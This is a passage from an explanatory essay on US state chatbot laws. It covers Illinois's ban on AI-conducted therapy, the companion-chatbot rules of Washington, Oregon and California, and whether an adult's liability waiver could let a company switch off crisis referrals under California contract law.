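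Illinois restricts who may offer therapy. A licensed professional can use AI for notes and similar support, but not to conduct the therapy. Even the support uses require the client's written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed. An adult client cannot waive the restriction by consenting to AI therapy. Self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy fall outside the ban, so it probably allows the conversation in case A. The Illinois definition of consent is unusually close to Faden and Beauchamp's. Agreement must be specific, informed and revocable, and accepting general terms of use does not count. Tennessee has a narrower rule, in force since July 2026, which bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental-health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

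The laws in Oregon and Washington will give companies further reasons for caution. Orrick describes Oregon's referrals as interruptions and reports damages of $1,000 per violation. In Washington, an injured user can recover actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold within a $25,000 cap, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. The eating-disorder requirement described in MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* covers people whose capacity is often hardest to judge. Businesses may also be surprised by the law's scope, since IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that a company could fall under Washington's definition just by trying to build brand loyalty through its chatbot.

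The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rates Washington's requirements as the most prescriptive of the three West Coast laws and California's as the most limited. A company that wants one national product may therefore design it to meet Washington's requirements and apply them to adults everywhere, including in states with no such law.

### How far a liability waiver holds

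A company might let an adult turn referrals off if she gives up the right to sue, but California law would limit how much this protected the company. SB 243 has no clause about waivers, but the state's Civil Code allows people to waive a legal advantage only if the law exists solely for their benefit. Lawmakers wrote SB 243 partly to produce public data on suicide risk, so a court could well decide that its duties serve the public and that a private agreement can't remove them. The Civil Code also makes unenforceable any contract that excuses a party from its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law, so a company that broke the referral rule could not easily rely on a waiver of that rule.

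Whether a release covers ordinary negligence is less certain. Courts often enforce releases for gyms and skydiving. But in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court rejected a release that a hospital had required from patients before admitting them, because people needed the service and had no power to bargain. If an uninsured man with nobody else to talk to had relied on a chatbot, his family would compare it to the hospital, while the company would compare it to a gym. In 2007 the California Supreme Court also held that a release could not excuse gross negligence, in a case about a disabled girl who drowned at a city summer camp.

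California courts have allowed a valid release to block a wrongful-death claim by the signer's family. A person can sometimes rescind a contract made while of unsound mind, so a waiver that the man in case B accepted on his fourth night awake would be open to challenge, while one that the woman in case A accepted on a good day would be harder to challenge.

A company could honour her preference without asking for a release. Requiring one would make her consent less voluntary, because she would have to give up her family's protection against the company's mistakes to stop seeing a phone number she already knows.
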